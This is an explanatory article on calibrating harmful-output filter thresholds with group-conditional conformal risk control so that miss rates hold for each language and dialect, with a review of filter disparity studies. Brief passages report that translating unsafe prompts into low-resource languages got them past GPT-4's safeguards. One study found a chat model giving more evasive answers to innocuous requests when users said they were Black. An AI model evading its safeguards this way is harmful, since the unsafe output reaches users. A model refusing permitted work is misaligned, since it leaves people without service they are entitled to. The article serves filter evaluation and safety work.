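# Group-conditional conformal risk control for harmful-output filters: guaranteeing miss rates for each language, dialect and user group

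## What a filter's miss-rate guarantee covers

Group-conditional conformal risk control is a statistical method that uses labelled examples to set the threshold at which a content filter blocks text. It guarantees that, on average, the filter will miss no more than a chosen share of the harmful texts within each group the operator has named in advance, such as users who write in one language. Companies that offer AI language models run such filters on what users send and what the models write.

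A harmful-output filter of this kind consists of a harm score and a threshold. A trained model gives each text a score, which is higher when the text is more likely to be harmful, and the service blocks any text that scores at or above the threshold. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the developer guide to the company's free filter, describes scores between 0 and 1 for thirteen categories of harm, each with a yes-or-no flag. In the guide's example, a still from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and only the violence score raises a flag. The guide tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as an automatic decision, so developers who want to block on the scores must choose a threshold. Google's *Safety settings* for its Gemini models also let developers choose a blocking level for each category, so that a video game maker, for example,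 can allow more content that rates as dangerous.

People often pick a filter's threshold by trying values on a few hundred examples and settling on a compromise. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), which describes a guard for prompts in Bangla, uses a threshold of 0.43, chosen on 348 development examples to balance catching unsafe prompts against false alarms on safe ones. It offers 0.35 as an alternative for operators who would rather catch more. Both values are sensible, but choosing them this way puts no bound on the share of future unsafe prompts that will get past the guard. Conformal risk control chooses the threshold so that such a bound exists.

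The method and everything below require a score, but some guards return only a verdict. *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guards adapted to a local language setting, uses as the score the probability that the guard's underlying model assigns to its first output word, "safe" or "unsafe". When this probability is unavailable, *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) searches over the guard's written instructions instead of over thresholds.

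### Misses and over-blocking

Suppose a filter screens 100,000 texts in a month and 2,000 of them are harmful. These and all other figures for this service are invented.

| | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful texts | 1,900 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harmless texts | 2,940 | 95,060 | 98,000 |

The miss rate, or false-negative rate, is the share of harmful texts that the filter lets through (100 of 2,000, or 5%). The over-blocking rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless texts that it blocks (2,940 of 98,000, or 3%). *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for guard models, defines both rates the same way.

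The same table yields other percentages that sound similar to the miss rate but have different denominators. About 0.1% of the texts that get through are harmful (100 of 95,160), so the company could truthfully advertise that 99.9% of what passes its filter is clean, even though the filter misses one harmful text in twenty. Overall accuracy is an even worse guide, because the filter errs on 3,040 texts, about 3% of the total, while a filter that blocked nothing would err on only 2%.

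Lowering the threshold blocks more outputs, both harmful and harmless, so the miss rate cannot rise and the over-blocking rate cannot fall. At a threshold of zero, the filter blocks every output, which makes the miss rate zero and the service useless. An operator who does not care about over-blocking can therefore meet any bound on the miss rate, so a guarantee on misses alone is not evidence that a filter is good.

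Written out, the miss rate at a threshold t is

(harmful texts scoring below t) ÷ (all harmful texts).

Harmless texts do not count toward the miss rate. If an operator labels 10,000 texts drawn at random from this service, only about 200 help estimate the miss rate, and the other 9,800 are informative only about over-blocking. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains that, in general, the sample size that matters for a guarantee about one label is the number of examples with that label. Its rule of thumb is that a target error rate of α requires roughly 1/α such examples before the guarantee is informative, which for a 5% miss rate means about 20 harmful texts.

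### Calibration examples and the next text

The calibration set is the set of labelled examples used to choose the threshold. These examples must be kept out of the filter's training. A model tends to score the harmful texts it trained on higher than new ones, so a threshold set on those texts would be too high and the filter would miss more than expected. Vovk (2012) remarks in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that the calibration set gets its name because it allows one to translate raw scores onto something like a probability scale. A harm score of 0.43, for example, means little until one knows that 5% of known harmful texts score below it.

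Drawing conclusions about the next, unknown text from those known ones requires assuming exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration examples and the new example would not change their joint probability. In the textbook's informal wording, the sequence is "equally likely to appear in any order". If someone received all the texts and their scores in a shuffled pile, nothing in the pile would help them guess which text arrived last.

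The assumption holds, for example, when a service draws 501 texts at random, without replacement, from all the harmful texts in last month's log, sets its threshold on the first 500 and applies it to the last. Each of the 501 was equally likely to be drawn last, so the last text is no more likely than any other to have the lowest score.

The guarantee can fail when the model underneath the filter changes. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its filter's model and warns in its guide that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time". Suppose a developer calibrates a threshold of 0.43 in March and OpenAI replaces the model in April. The calibration scores then come from the old model and the new text's score from the new one, so the threshold refers to a scale that is no longer in use, even if the users and their texts have not changed.

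Real deployment falls somewhere between these cases. Next month's texts are not a random draw from last month's log, and an operator has to monitor how far they differ from such a draw, because the calibration set alone cannot show this.

If exchangeability holds, conformal risk control picks a threshold at which the next harmful text has at most an α chance of getting through. This probability is taken over both the new text and the calibration set, as Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022) note in *Conformal Risk Control*, the paper that introduced the method. The guarantee therefore bounds the average miss rate over all the calibration sets the service might have drawn, and an unlucky draw can produce a threshold with a miss rate above α. Operators can instead get a bound that holds with high probability for the threshold they deploy, but *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) points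 out that this requires a more cautious threshold and usually a larger calibration set.

### What an average hides

Return to the invented service, with its 2,000 harmful texts and 100 misses. Suppose that 1,900 of the harmful texts are in English and 100 are in Swahili, and that the filter misses 57 of the English ones and 43 of the Swahili ones. The miss rate is 3% in English and 43% in Swahili, and the overall rate is

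0.95 × 3% + 0.05 × 43% = 2.85% + 2.15% = 5%.

An operator who promised a miss rate of at most 5% has kept the promise, because the overall rate is 5%. But the filter misses less than 5% of harmful outputs for English speakers and 43% for Swahili speakers. More calibration data with the same mix of languages would bring the overall rate closer to 5% without lowering the rate for Swahili speakers.

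If the overall miss rate is α and a group accounts for a share w of the harmful texts, the group's own miss rate can be as high as α/w. For Swahili that is 5% divided by 5%, or 100%, so a filter could miss every harmful text in Swahili and still meet the average guarantee, provided it misses none in English. Because w is a share of harmful texts and not of users, a language with a fifth of the users but very few harmful texts would barely affect the overall miss rate.

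The operator can also use the same arithmetic to protect each group by setting a stricter overall target. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5% in any group that makes up at least 5% of the harmful texts, the operator can set the overall target at 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Angelopoulos and colleagues discuss this method in their textbook and call it trivial because it doesn't try to identify where the difficulty lies. By the 1/α rule, the operator now needs about 400 harmful examples instead of 20. The threshold also has to come down for everybody, so the filter blocks more of English speakers' harmless text because it scores Swahili badly.

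A single threshold can still give nearly the same miss rate in English and Swahili if harmful texts in the two languages have similar score distributions. If harmful texts in one language systematically score lower, the filter will miss a larger share of them. Whether they do has to be measured.

Vovk illustrated the problem with averages in 2012, using a predictor whose 5% error rate was 10% for men and 0% for women, and remarked that both could reasonably object to the 5%. Developers still tend to get averages. In June 2026 OpenAI published an information sheet on its filter, *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers*, with one performance figure for each category of harm, ranging from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. Each figure is the area under a precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over all possible thresholds and so is not a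 miss rate at any of them. Its only statement about languages is that the latest update improved accuracy across forty of them compared with the previous model. That may well be true, but a developer with Swahili-speaking users still could not work out from the sheet how many harmful Swahili texts the filter will miss.

### Average, group and individual promises

A marginal guarantee bounds the miss rate averaged over everyone's harmful texts. A group-conditional guarantee bounds it separately within each named group, so English and Swahili would each have their own 5% limit. An individual guarantee would bound the chance of a miss for each input. Vovk, building on work by Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman, proved that no useful guarantee of this kind is possible without further assumptions about the data.

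A filter or predictor can meet its marginal target while doing badly on rare or difficult groups. In *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, Aldirawi and Guo (2026) prove that setting a separate threshold for each group keeps the bound in every group, for samples of any size. Finer groups require more data, but this group-conditional guarantee needs no stronger assumption than the marginal one. If all the texts are exchangeable, so are the harmful Swahili texts among them.

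The methods build on conformal prediction, which attaches a guaranteed error rate to the output of any predictive model. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik began this line of work in 1998. In 2003, Vovk and colleagues added a version whose guarantee holds within categories. The review *Conformal Prediction* (2020) explains that they named it after the painter Piet Mondrian, whose canvases divide a rectangle into smaller ones. Conformal risk control followed in 2022 and extended the guarantee from plain errors to other kinds of loss, including the false-negative rate.

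The theory also allows groups smaller than a language. Swahili has dialects, its speakers live in several countries, and an operator might want a separate bound for teenagers or for each category of harm. But in the invented service, only one text in a thousand is both harmful and in Swahili. A 5% bound requires about 20 such texts, so annotators would have to read about 20,000 randomly drawn texts to find enough. Splitting Swahili into ten equal groups would raise that to about 200,000. If a group has fewer examples than the minimum, Aldirawi and Guo's rule falls back on its most cautious setting, which for a filter means meeting the bound by blocking everything the group writes, leaving the group with no service. How finely can an operator divide its users before the guarantee for each group becomes useless or requires an impractical amount of labelling and waiting?

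## Measuring how filters differ between languages and dialects

A group needs its own threshold only if the filter scores that group's texts differently from other groups' texts. An operator can check this before calibration by running the filter on comparable texts from each group and counting the errors.

### Comparable texts and both kinds of error

Logs are a poor source for this comparison. If a filter misses more of the harmful texts in last month's Swahili log than in the English one, it may read Swahili badly, or Swahili speakers may have sent more veiled threats and fewer blunt ones. Matched texts, which put the same content into each language or dialect, rule out the second explanation. Machine translation produces them cheaply, but people do not write the way translation software does, and a translation can soften a threat. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural,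 Moderation Is Lexical*, recommend having native speakers write or check the cases. They also want each harmful text to have a harmless counterpart that looks like it, such as the same slur in an attack and in a show of solidarity. (All three work for or advise a company that builds moderation tools, though their code and results are public.)

*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware AI's technical report on an open guard model, shows how much a comparison can mislead when languages are tested on different prompts. It compares the smaller model's over-blocking rate of 22.5% for Chinese, Japanese and Korean with 4.3% for English, but the English figure is an average over seven separate English benchmarks. In the report's table of results by language group, the English rate is 22.1%, so the difference almost disappears. The model misses 1.4% of harmful prompts in the three East Asian languages, which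 is lower than the 9.5% it misses on the English benchmarks but higher than the 0.3% for English in the table. The table almost certainly gives the right comparison, because its averages equal the mean over the 17 languages of PolyGuardPrompts, a test set made largely by translating the same English prompts.

Reports have to show the over-blocking rate and the miss rate side by side. Sabadin and colleagues ran a list of offensive words on tests in eleven languages, and it flagged none of the harmless Hindi texts, the lowest over-blocking rate of any language. That rate alone would suggest that the list treats Hindi speakers best, but the list also missed every hateful Hindi text. The tests spell Hindi in Latin letters, as many people do online, while the list has its Hindi words in Devanagari script, so nothing matched.

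### How many texts a comparison needs

Small groups give imprecise rates. Sabadin and colleagues recommend reporting each rate with a Wilson 95% interval, which collects all the true rates under which the observed count would not be surprising. If a filter misses a share p of n harmful texts, the interval runs between the two values of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

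A filter that misses 1 of 20 harmful texts has an observed miss rate of 5% and an interval from 1% to 24%. If it misses none of the 20, the interval still extends to 16%, whereas the simpler textbook interval (p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) has zero width. In the invented service, 43 misses among 100 Swahili texts give an interval from 34% to 53%, and 57 among 1,900 English texts give one from 2.3% to 3.9%. These intervals are too far apart for chance to plausibly explain the difference.

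Comparing many languages creates a further problem, because chance alone can produce a large gap between the best and the worst. In a simulation by Sabadin and colleagues, ten languages all had a true error rate of 10%. The gap between the highest and lowest measured rates averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 test cases per language and 4.6 points with 400. They therefore recommend shuffling the errors at random among the languages many times and comparing the observed gap with the gaps that the shuffling produces. The usual alternative, a bootstrap interval built by resampling the data, should have contained a true gap of 10 points in 95% of simulations but did so in only 64–76%.

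By their calculation, an evaluation needs about 200 cases per language to have an 80% chance of detecting one language with a 20% error rate when the others have 10%. Detecting a 15% rate takes about 800 per language. These counts apply separately to harmful and harmless texts. In the invented service, finding 200 harmful Swahili texts would mean reading about 200,000 randomly drawn ones, ten times the minimum for setting a 5% threshold. Every study below that measures misses avoids this reading by using texts written or translated for the test.

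Such tests can also provide less evidence than their size suggests. Sabadin and colleagues used about 140 hateful statements per language, but these come from only about 20 sentence templates, and a filter that misses one version of a sentence will probably miss the others. The gap expected from chance alone is therefore about 1.7 times as large as it would be for independent texts.

### Harmful text that scores too low

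A filter that uses one threshold for everyone can fail a group in two ways. If the group's harmful texts score lower than harmful texts elsewhere, the filter misses more of them. If all the group's texts score higher, including harmless ones, the filter misses less harm but blocks more of what the group writes. Lowering the threshold for the group reduces the misses in the first case, and raising it reduces the over-blocking in the second, but each change increases the other kind of error.

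The best-known early evidence of misses comes from a chat model's own safeguards, not a separate filter. In 2023 Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data, and the share that got past GPT-4's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%. Guard models can have the same weakness. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that in early tests the miss rate was well above the English rate when harmful prompts were translated, but gives no figures. It attributes the gap to English-only training.

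Sabadin and colleagues report figures for five open systems, which they tested on HateCheck and its multilingual version, test suites that native-speaking experts wrote or validated. The harmful texts were hateful statements without slurs, profanity or explicit insults, and the harmless ones were texts that resemble hate speech, such as replies that quote hate to reject it. Two of the systems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard, were recent multilingual guards. The Qwen3Guard family reportedly covers 119 languages, and PolyGuard covers 17.

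| | Qwen3Guard misses | Qwen3Guard over-blocks | PolyGuard misses | PolyGuard over-blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8.6% | 26.2% | 0.7% | 60.7% |
| Polish | 18.6% | 31.1% | 2.9% | 63.9% |
| Arabic | 63.4% | 28.7% | 15.9% | 69.0% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 77.1% | 19.9% | 40.0% | 56.7% |

Over-blocking rates are high in every language because the harmless texts are deliberately difficult and both guards are meant for judging requests to a chatbot rather than hate speech. For each guard, the differences in over-blocking among the eleven languages are no larger than chance would produce. The differences in misses are far larger, so these guards mostly show the first pattern.

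A larger model helped little in the worst-served languages. Sabadin and colleagues measured how often a filter scores a randomly chosen hateful statement above a randomly chosen non-hateful look-alike, which would happen half the time by chance. From the smallest Qwen3Guard model to the 8-billion-parameter one, this figure rose from 0.65 to 0.81 on average in nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic, and it stayed at 0.54 in Hindi. People can classify these texts well, since individual native speakers sorted them with a balanced accuracy of 0.86 in Arabic and 0.92 in Hindi.

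Calibration cannot fix scores like these. If a filter ranks hateful texts and harmless look-alikes no better than chance, a threshold that misses only 5% of the hateful texts will block about 95% of the look-alikes. It would block a smaller share of everyday harmless texts, which resemble hate much less, but the test does not measure that share.

### Text that scores too high

The record on over-blocking is longer and mostly concerns African American English. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. In the same year Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber found racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five Twitter datasets. Part of the bias came from the labels. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap's team told them which dialect it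 was probably in. Labels with this bias would distort a calibration set as they did the training data.

Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, ran toxic-bert, a widely used open toxicity classifier, on 10,000 tweets in African American English and 10,000 in Standard American English. The mean toxicity score was 0.28 for African American English and 0.15 for Standard American English. At every threshold except the extremes, the classifier flagged a larger share of the African American English tweets. This result is weak evidence for the second pattern. The two sets of tweets are not matched, and a statistical model assigned their dialects. Ghimire also assumes that all 20,000 tweets are harmless and so counts every flag as a false alarm, though he acknowledges that the assumption may be wrong. Some of the gap could therefore come from differences in the tweets' content. The study also cannot measure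 a miss rate, because it treats no tweet as harmful.

An early design of HaloGuard added translations of harmful prompts but not of harmless ones, so the model learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of harm. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" as harmful with near certainty. The released models were trained on translations of both kinds, and for most languages in the table they block harmless prompts at a rate close to or below the English one. The exceptions are Indic and Southeast Asian languages, where the smaller model blocks 68.5% and 62.7% of harmless prompts. These figures are probably for Hindi and Thai alone, since PolyGuardPrompts includes no other Indic or Southeast Asian languages.

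*HaloGuard 1.0* attributes the two bad results partly to these groups having the lowest share of harmful examples in the training data, at 28.7% and 30.1%. That cannot be right as stated, because the same report gives a lower share, 25.4%, for Chinese, Japanese and Korean, which do not have the problem. Miss rates are also higher in the two groups, at 5.8% and 8.7%, compared with 0.3% in English. The scores for these groups are too high and also separate harmful from harmless text poorly, and raising the threshold would fix only the first problem.

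The label "Hindi" can cover two groups, text in Devanagari and text in Latin letters. HaloGuard, whose translators were told to write Hindi in Devanagari, over-blocks Hindi heavily, while Qwen3Guard misses most hateful Hindi in Latin letters. The guards and the tests also differ, so script may not be the only reason for the different results, but an operator with Hindi-speaking users would want to measure the two scripts separately before giving them one threshold.

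### Dialects can push filters in opposite directions

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, compared filters on the same content in several English dialects. They took 2,216 harmful and 2,400 harmless prompts for image generators in Standard American English and had a language model rewrite each one in five dialects, producing 23,080 rewritten prompts. They ran three filters that read only the prompt: the open classifiers NSFW-T and LatentGuard, and OpenAI's moderation filter. The filters' results, converted to miss rates and over-blocking rates, are as follows.

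| | NSFW-T misses | NSFW-T over-blocks | LatentGuard misses | LatentGuard over-blocks | OpenAI misses | OpenAI over-blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 28.4% | 15.6% | 62.7% | 3.8% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| African American | 11.9% | 32.4% | 47.6% | 8.1% | 73.1% | 0.1% |
| Chicano | 23.9% | 43.8% | 54.8% | 2.8% | 71.8% | 0.2% |
| Singaporean | 25.9% | 21.3% | 58.1% | 8.6% | 71.5% | 0.3% |
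| Indian | 30.6% | 15.7% | 65.4% | 1.3% | 70.2% | 0.2% |
| Jamaican | 26.8% | 8.0% | 58.3% | 6.5% | 74.6% | 0.2% |

NSFW-T's miss rate in African American English is less than half its rate in Standard American English, and it blocks harmless prompts twice as often, which fits the second pattern. OpenAI's filter shows a mild version of the first pattern. Its miss rate, already 70% in Standard American English, is slightly higher in African American English, and it blocks almost no harmless prompts. The same group of speakers would therefore need a higher threshold on NSFW-T and a lower one on OpenAI's filter. Kim and colleagues describe LatentGuard as over-flagging harmful prompts in dialect, which for an operator means a lower miss rate. Dialect does not always make filters block more. Indian English barely changes the results of NSFW-T or OpenAI's filter, and NSFW-T blocks only half as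 many harmless prompts in Jamaican English as in the standard dialect.

A filter might react to any unusual spelling, so as a control, Kim and colleagues added random typos to the standard prompts. They added typos until each prompt was as far from its original as the dialect version was, as measured by CLIP, a text-encoding model. Chicano English raised NSFW-T's over-blocking by 28.2 points, while the matching typos lowered it by 0.1, so this filter does respond to the dialect. The evidence for a dialect effect is weaker for OpenAI's filter. Jamaican English lowered its detection by 4.6 points, but typos alone lowered it by 2.8, so more than half of the loss may have nothing to do with dialect. For African American English the loss was 3.1 points, of which typos account for 1.2.

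OpenAI's filter also missed more outside English. It caught 31.9% of the harmful prompts in Standard German but 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. Over-blocking did not change significantly in either language. A single miss-rate guarantee for German would average over the difference between Standard German and Bavarian, just as an overall guarantee averages over languages.

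Where possible, better training may take less work than finer calibration. Kim and colleagues trained a filter of NSFW-T's type on Standard American English alone, and its over-blocking rate in the dialects differed from its rate in Standard American English by 11.5 points on average. When dialect prompts made up 1% of the training data, the difference fell below 0.2 points. However, the training and test prompts came from the same language model and no native speakers checked them, so real dialect speakers might see less improvement.

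*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) seems at first to contradict the findings of over-blocking. Haq and Saldías gave two open chat models the openings of Wikipedia sentences to complete. The user either stated a race or nationality, or wrote the instruction in a dialect. Qwen-3-VL-8B never refused. Gemma-3-12B was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when the user claimed to be Black rather than White. This difference almost vanished when the user wrote in African American English without stating a race, which Haq and Saldías call a "dialect jailbreak".

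The study's counts support a narrower conclusion, that evasive answers fell because users no longer stated their identity. Out of about 2,200 prompts in each condition, Gemma gave 630 evasive answers to users who said they were Black, 116 to users of African American English and 95 to users of Standard American English who stated no identity. African American English drew slightly more evasive answers than the standard dialect, and only Singaporean English, with 16, drew clearly fewer. Only 38 of the 1,743 evasive answers cited a policy or said outright that the model could not help, and many of the others, such as requests for the full prompt, may have reflected confusion. The study measures what a chat model declines to do with mostly innocuous sentences, so it has little bearing on how many harmful texts a separate filter misses.

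### Guards that miss most in English

Most of these results suggest that guards miss more harm the further a language is from English, but Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, found two guards that miss less. Their benchmark starts from questions that doctors, teachers, lawyers and other experts in six African countries wrote to provoke unsafe answers. Language models turned each question into a set of local rules and two conversations, one in which the assistant follows the rules and one in which it breaks them. Google Translate then translated everything into African languages, and 2,307 test items in ten languages passed a translation quality check.

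Abdullahi and colleagues tested eight guards and seven general-purpose models and scored each with F1, a measure out of 100 that drops when a model misses violations or raises false alarms. Most did worse outside English. When both the rules and the conversations were in African languages, the smaller version of OpenAI's open guard gpt-oss-safeguard fell from 97.3 to 78.3. NeMoGuard, an English-only guard, fell from 36.9 to 1.4, so it caught hardly any violations. But PolyGuard and CultureGuard, two guards with multilingual training, had their highest miss rates in English.

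Fewer misses do not mean that these guards work better in African languages. CultureGuard's F1 fell from 86.8 in English to 67.0 in African languages. If it missed fewer violations, it must have raised many more false alarms. A guard that flagged every conversation would score about 67 on this test, because roughly half of the conversations break the rules by design. CultureGuard therefore looks like another case of the second pattern, with few misses because it flags so much.

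PolyGuard's results are harder to explain, because Sabadin and colleagues found that it missed less hate in English than in any of the ten other languages they tested. The two tests define harm differently. PolyGuard uses fixed categories of harm, which may not cover, for example, a breach of a local rule about health advice in Nigeria. It may correctly classify such a conversation as outside its categories in English and let it through, but flag more conversations of all kinds in Yoruba and catch the violation by accident. This would explain why the results differ, but neither study tested it. An operator therefore cannot rely on a group's miss rate from a benchmark that defines harm differently from its own policy.

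The benchmark's error rates for single languages also need to be read with caution. Across selected models, they range from 24% in Swahili to 44% in Nyanja when everything is in the African language, and they combine misses with false alarms. Nyanja has only 39 test items. For one model, 17 errors out of 39 would give a Wilson interval of 29% to 59%, which includes the 32% for Zulu. Translation quality also differs between languages. One native speaker per language checked translations for only four languages, and Abdullahi and colleagues applied the resulting cut-off to all the others.

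### What platforms must publish in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation by language. Article 15 requires online intermediaries, except most small companies, to report on their content moderation at least once a year. According to the European Commission, these reports should include the accuracy and error rate of automated moderation. Under Article 42, very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must report every six months and give the accuracy indicators "broken down by each official language of the Member States" (quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) set a common format for the reports. The first reports from very large platforms in this format cover July to December 2025 and were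 due by the end of February 2026.

The duty covers only official languages of the Member States, so a platform need not report on Arabic, Hindi or Swahili, and Bavarian counts as German. It does not apply to a company that filters only its own chatbot, unless the Commission has designated the service as very large. The two articles also require accuracy and error rates, but do not require platforms to report misses separately from over-blocking. If a platform counted only the removals it reversed on appeal as errors, its error rate would measure over-blocking and omit misses.

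Outsiders have had trouble checking such figures. Zornetta (2026) notes that critics have long regarded platforms' transparency reports more as public relations than as accountability. She therefore counts the audits required by Article 37 among the act's most significant innovations.

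## Choosing the kind of guarantee and setting one threshold

The threshold an operator should set depends on whether the bound on misses must hold on average over possible calibration sets or, with a stated confidence, for the one threshold deployed. At 95% confidence, the smallest workable calibration set is about three times as large for the second kind of bound as for the first. The mathematics is the same for one language as for all users together, so this section explains it for a single population.

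### The conformal risk control rule

Conformal risk control starts with a loss, Lᵢ(t), which measures how badly the filter did on calibration example i at threshold t. The loss must lie between 0 and some maximum B, and it must never rise as the threshold falls and the filter gets stricter. For misses, Lᵢ(t) is 1 if harmful text i scores below t and 0 otherwise, so B is 1.

With n calibration examples and a target α, the operator picks the highest threshold t at which

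(L₁(t) + L₂(t) + … + Lₙ(t) + B) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α.

If no threshold passes, the operator blocks everything. The formula is an ordinary average with an added term, B, which stands in for the unknown loss on the next text. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the expected loss on that text is then at most α.

To begin the proof, suppose the operator could also see the next example and used t*, the highest threshold at which the average of all n + 1 losses is at most α. With 19 calibration texts, one new text and a 5% target, t* lets the filter miss one of the 20 texts, so t* equals the second-lowest score.

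The value of t* depends on the n + 1 examples but not on their order. Because the examples are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to be any of them. Its expected loss at t* is therefore the average of the n + 1 losses, which is at most α by construction. In the small example, the filter misses the new text only if that text has the lowest of the 20 scores, which has a probability of 1 in 20.

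The operator cannot compute t* without the new example's loss, so the rule substitutes B, the largest value that loss could take. Any threshold that passes with B would also pass with the true loss, so the operator's threshold is never higher than t*. The loss cannot rise as the threshold falls, so the new example's loss is no larger than it would have been at t*, and its expected value is also at most α.

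Two technical conditions must hold. Blocking everything must bring the loss down to α or less, and a loss that jumps at some threshold must take its lower value at that threshold. A filter that blocks texts scoring at or above the threshold meets both. The argument doesn't depend on how good the filter is, but a poor filter ends up with a lower threshold and blocks more harmless text.

Angelopoulos and colleagues also show that the rule is not much stricter than it needs to be. If the losses are independent draws from one distribution, are never negative and have zero probability of jumping at any threshold fixed in advance, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). For misses, the last condition means that harm scores are continuous, so ties have zero probability, and the lower bound rises to α − 1/(n + 1). With 999 harmful examples and a 5% target, the expected miss rate then lies between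 4.9% and 5%. Some commercial detectors break this condition because they return only a coarse severity level. Many harmful texts then share a level, and the threshold has to catch all of them or none. The expected miss rate still stays at or below α, but it can fall far below.

### Counting misses

Let r be α(n + 1) rounded down to a whole number. For yes-or-no misses, the operator sorts the scores of the n harmful calibration texts from lowest to highest and blocks every text that scores at or above the r-th smallest. This leaves r − 1 calibration texts below the threshold.

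With 100 harmful Swahili texts and a 5% target, α(n + 1) is 5.05, so r is 5 and the threshold is the fifth-lowest score. The filter misses four of the 100 texts, and the next harmful Swahili text has a 5 in 101 (4.95%) chance of scoring below the threshold. In the invented service, the old threshold missed 43 of these texts, so the new one would be much lower. How much harmless Swahili text it would block depends on the scores of harmless texts, which this set does not include.

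Rounding down can waste examples. With a 5% target and 37 harmful texts, α(n + 1) is 1.9, so r is 1 and the expected miss rate is only 2.6%. Two more texts raise r to 2 and the expected miss rate to exactly 5%. For this target, it therefore makes sense to stop collecting at 19, 39, 59 and so on harmful texts.

If α(n + 1) is below 1, r is zero and the operator has to block everything. The smallest usable calibration set has 1/α − 1 harmful texts, which is 19 for a 5% target, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. At these sizes, the threshold is the lowest score in the set, so one wrong label can make it far too low. If an annotator marks a friendly greeting as harmful and the filter scores it near zero, the threshold drops to near zero and the filter blocks almost everything.

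### How far one calibration can stray

The guarantee in expectation averages over lucky and unlucky calibration sets. If the harmful texts are independent and their scores continuous, the true miss rate at the r-th smallest score varies between calibration sets in the same way as the r-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. This is the Beta distribution with parameters r and n + 1 − r, and its mean is r/(n + 1). *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses this distribution to limit false alarms, and it also works for misses if one counts from the low end of the scores.

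With 19 examples and a 5% target, the threshold is the lowest of the 19 scores. The true miss rate exceeds x if none of the 19 examples falls among the lowest-scoring share x of all harmful texts, which has probability (1 − x)¹⁹. The miss rate therefore exceeds 5% in 37.7% of calibrations. Even though the guarantee holds, an operator who calibrates once has a 13.5% chance of deploying a filter that misses more than 10% of harmful texts, twice the target.

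A larger calibration set narrows the spread of the miss rate and makes large excesses rare, but about half of all calibrations will still end up slightly above the target. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is about 0.7 percentage points, and the chance of exceeding 6% is about 8%. The chance of exceeding 5% rises to about 48%, because the distribution is now almost symmetric around its mean of 5%.

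Angelopoulos and colleagues measured a similar spread on medical images. They set a 10% target for the average share of tumour pixels that a model misses, calibrated on 1,000 images, and repeated the test over 1,000 random splits of the data. The miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so it must have exceeded 10% in many splits. Part of the spread comes from measuring the rate on only 781 test images.

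### A bound for the threshold in use

An operator who wants more certainty can demand that the true miss rate at the deployed threshold be at most α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The operator then picks the largest r for which the Beta distribution puts no more than δ of its probability above α. The most cautious choice is r = 1, with no calibration misses at all. Its chance of exceeding α is (1 − α)ⁿ, so the operator needs

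n ≥ log δ ÷ log(1 − α).

The table gives the smallest sample for each kind of guarantee, with 95% confidence (δ = 5%) for the second. It also gives the number of randomly drawn texts that annotators would have to read on average if 2% are harmful, as in the invented service.

| Target miss rate | Harmful texts, in expectation | Texts to read | Harmful texts, 95% confidence | Texts to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
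| 5% | 19 | 950 | 59 | 2,950 |
| 1% | 99 | 4,950 | 299 | 14,950 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49,950 | 2,995 | 149,750 |

Above the minimum, the price of confidence is a lower threshold. The next table compares the two guarantees for a 5% target.

| Harmful texts | Threshold, in expectation | Chance that the true miss rate exceeds 5% | Threshold, 95% confidence | Expected miss rate there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
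| 19 | lowest score | 38% | none | – |
| 59 | 3rd lowest | 43% | lowest score | 1.7% |
| 100 | 5th lowest | 44% | 2nd lowest | 2.0% |
| 999 | 50th lowest | 48% | 39th lowest | 3.9% |

With 59 texts, the operator has to aim for a miss rate of 1.7% to be confident of staying under 5%, and this stricter target makes the filter block more harmless text. With 999 texts, the gap between the target and 5% is small.

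The confident version also needs a stronger assumption. Gao points out that exchangeability is not enough and that the calibration examples must be drawn independently from the population the filter will be used on. A set of 59 variations on 20 sentences therefore cannot be counted as 59 independent examples.

Operators can also start from a threshold and calculate the miss rate it guarantees. Suppose a filter misses k of n independent harmful texts at a threshold fixed beforehand. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound is the miss rate at which k or fewer misses would have probability δ, which is the 1 − δ quantile of the Beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k. At 95% confidence, the bound is just under 5% for no misses among 59 texts and 21.6% for one miss among 20. The Wilson interval suits comparisons between languages but is an approximation, while the Clopper–Pearson bound always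 has at least the stated confidence.

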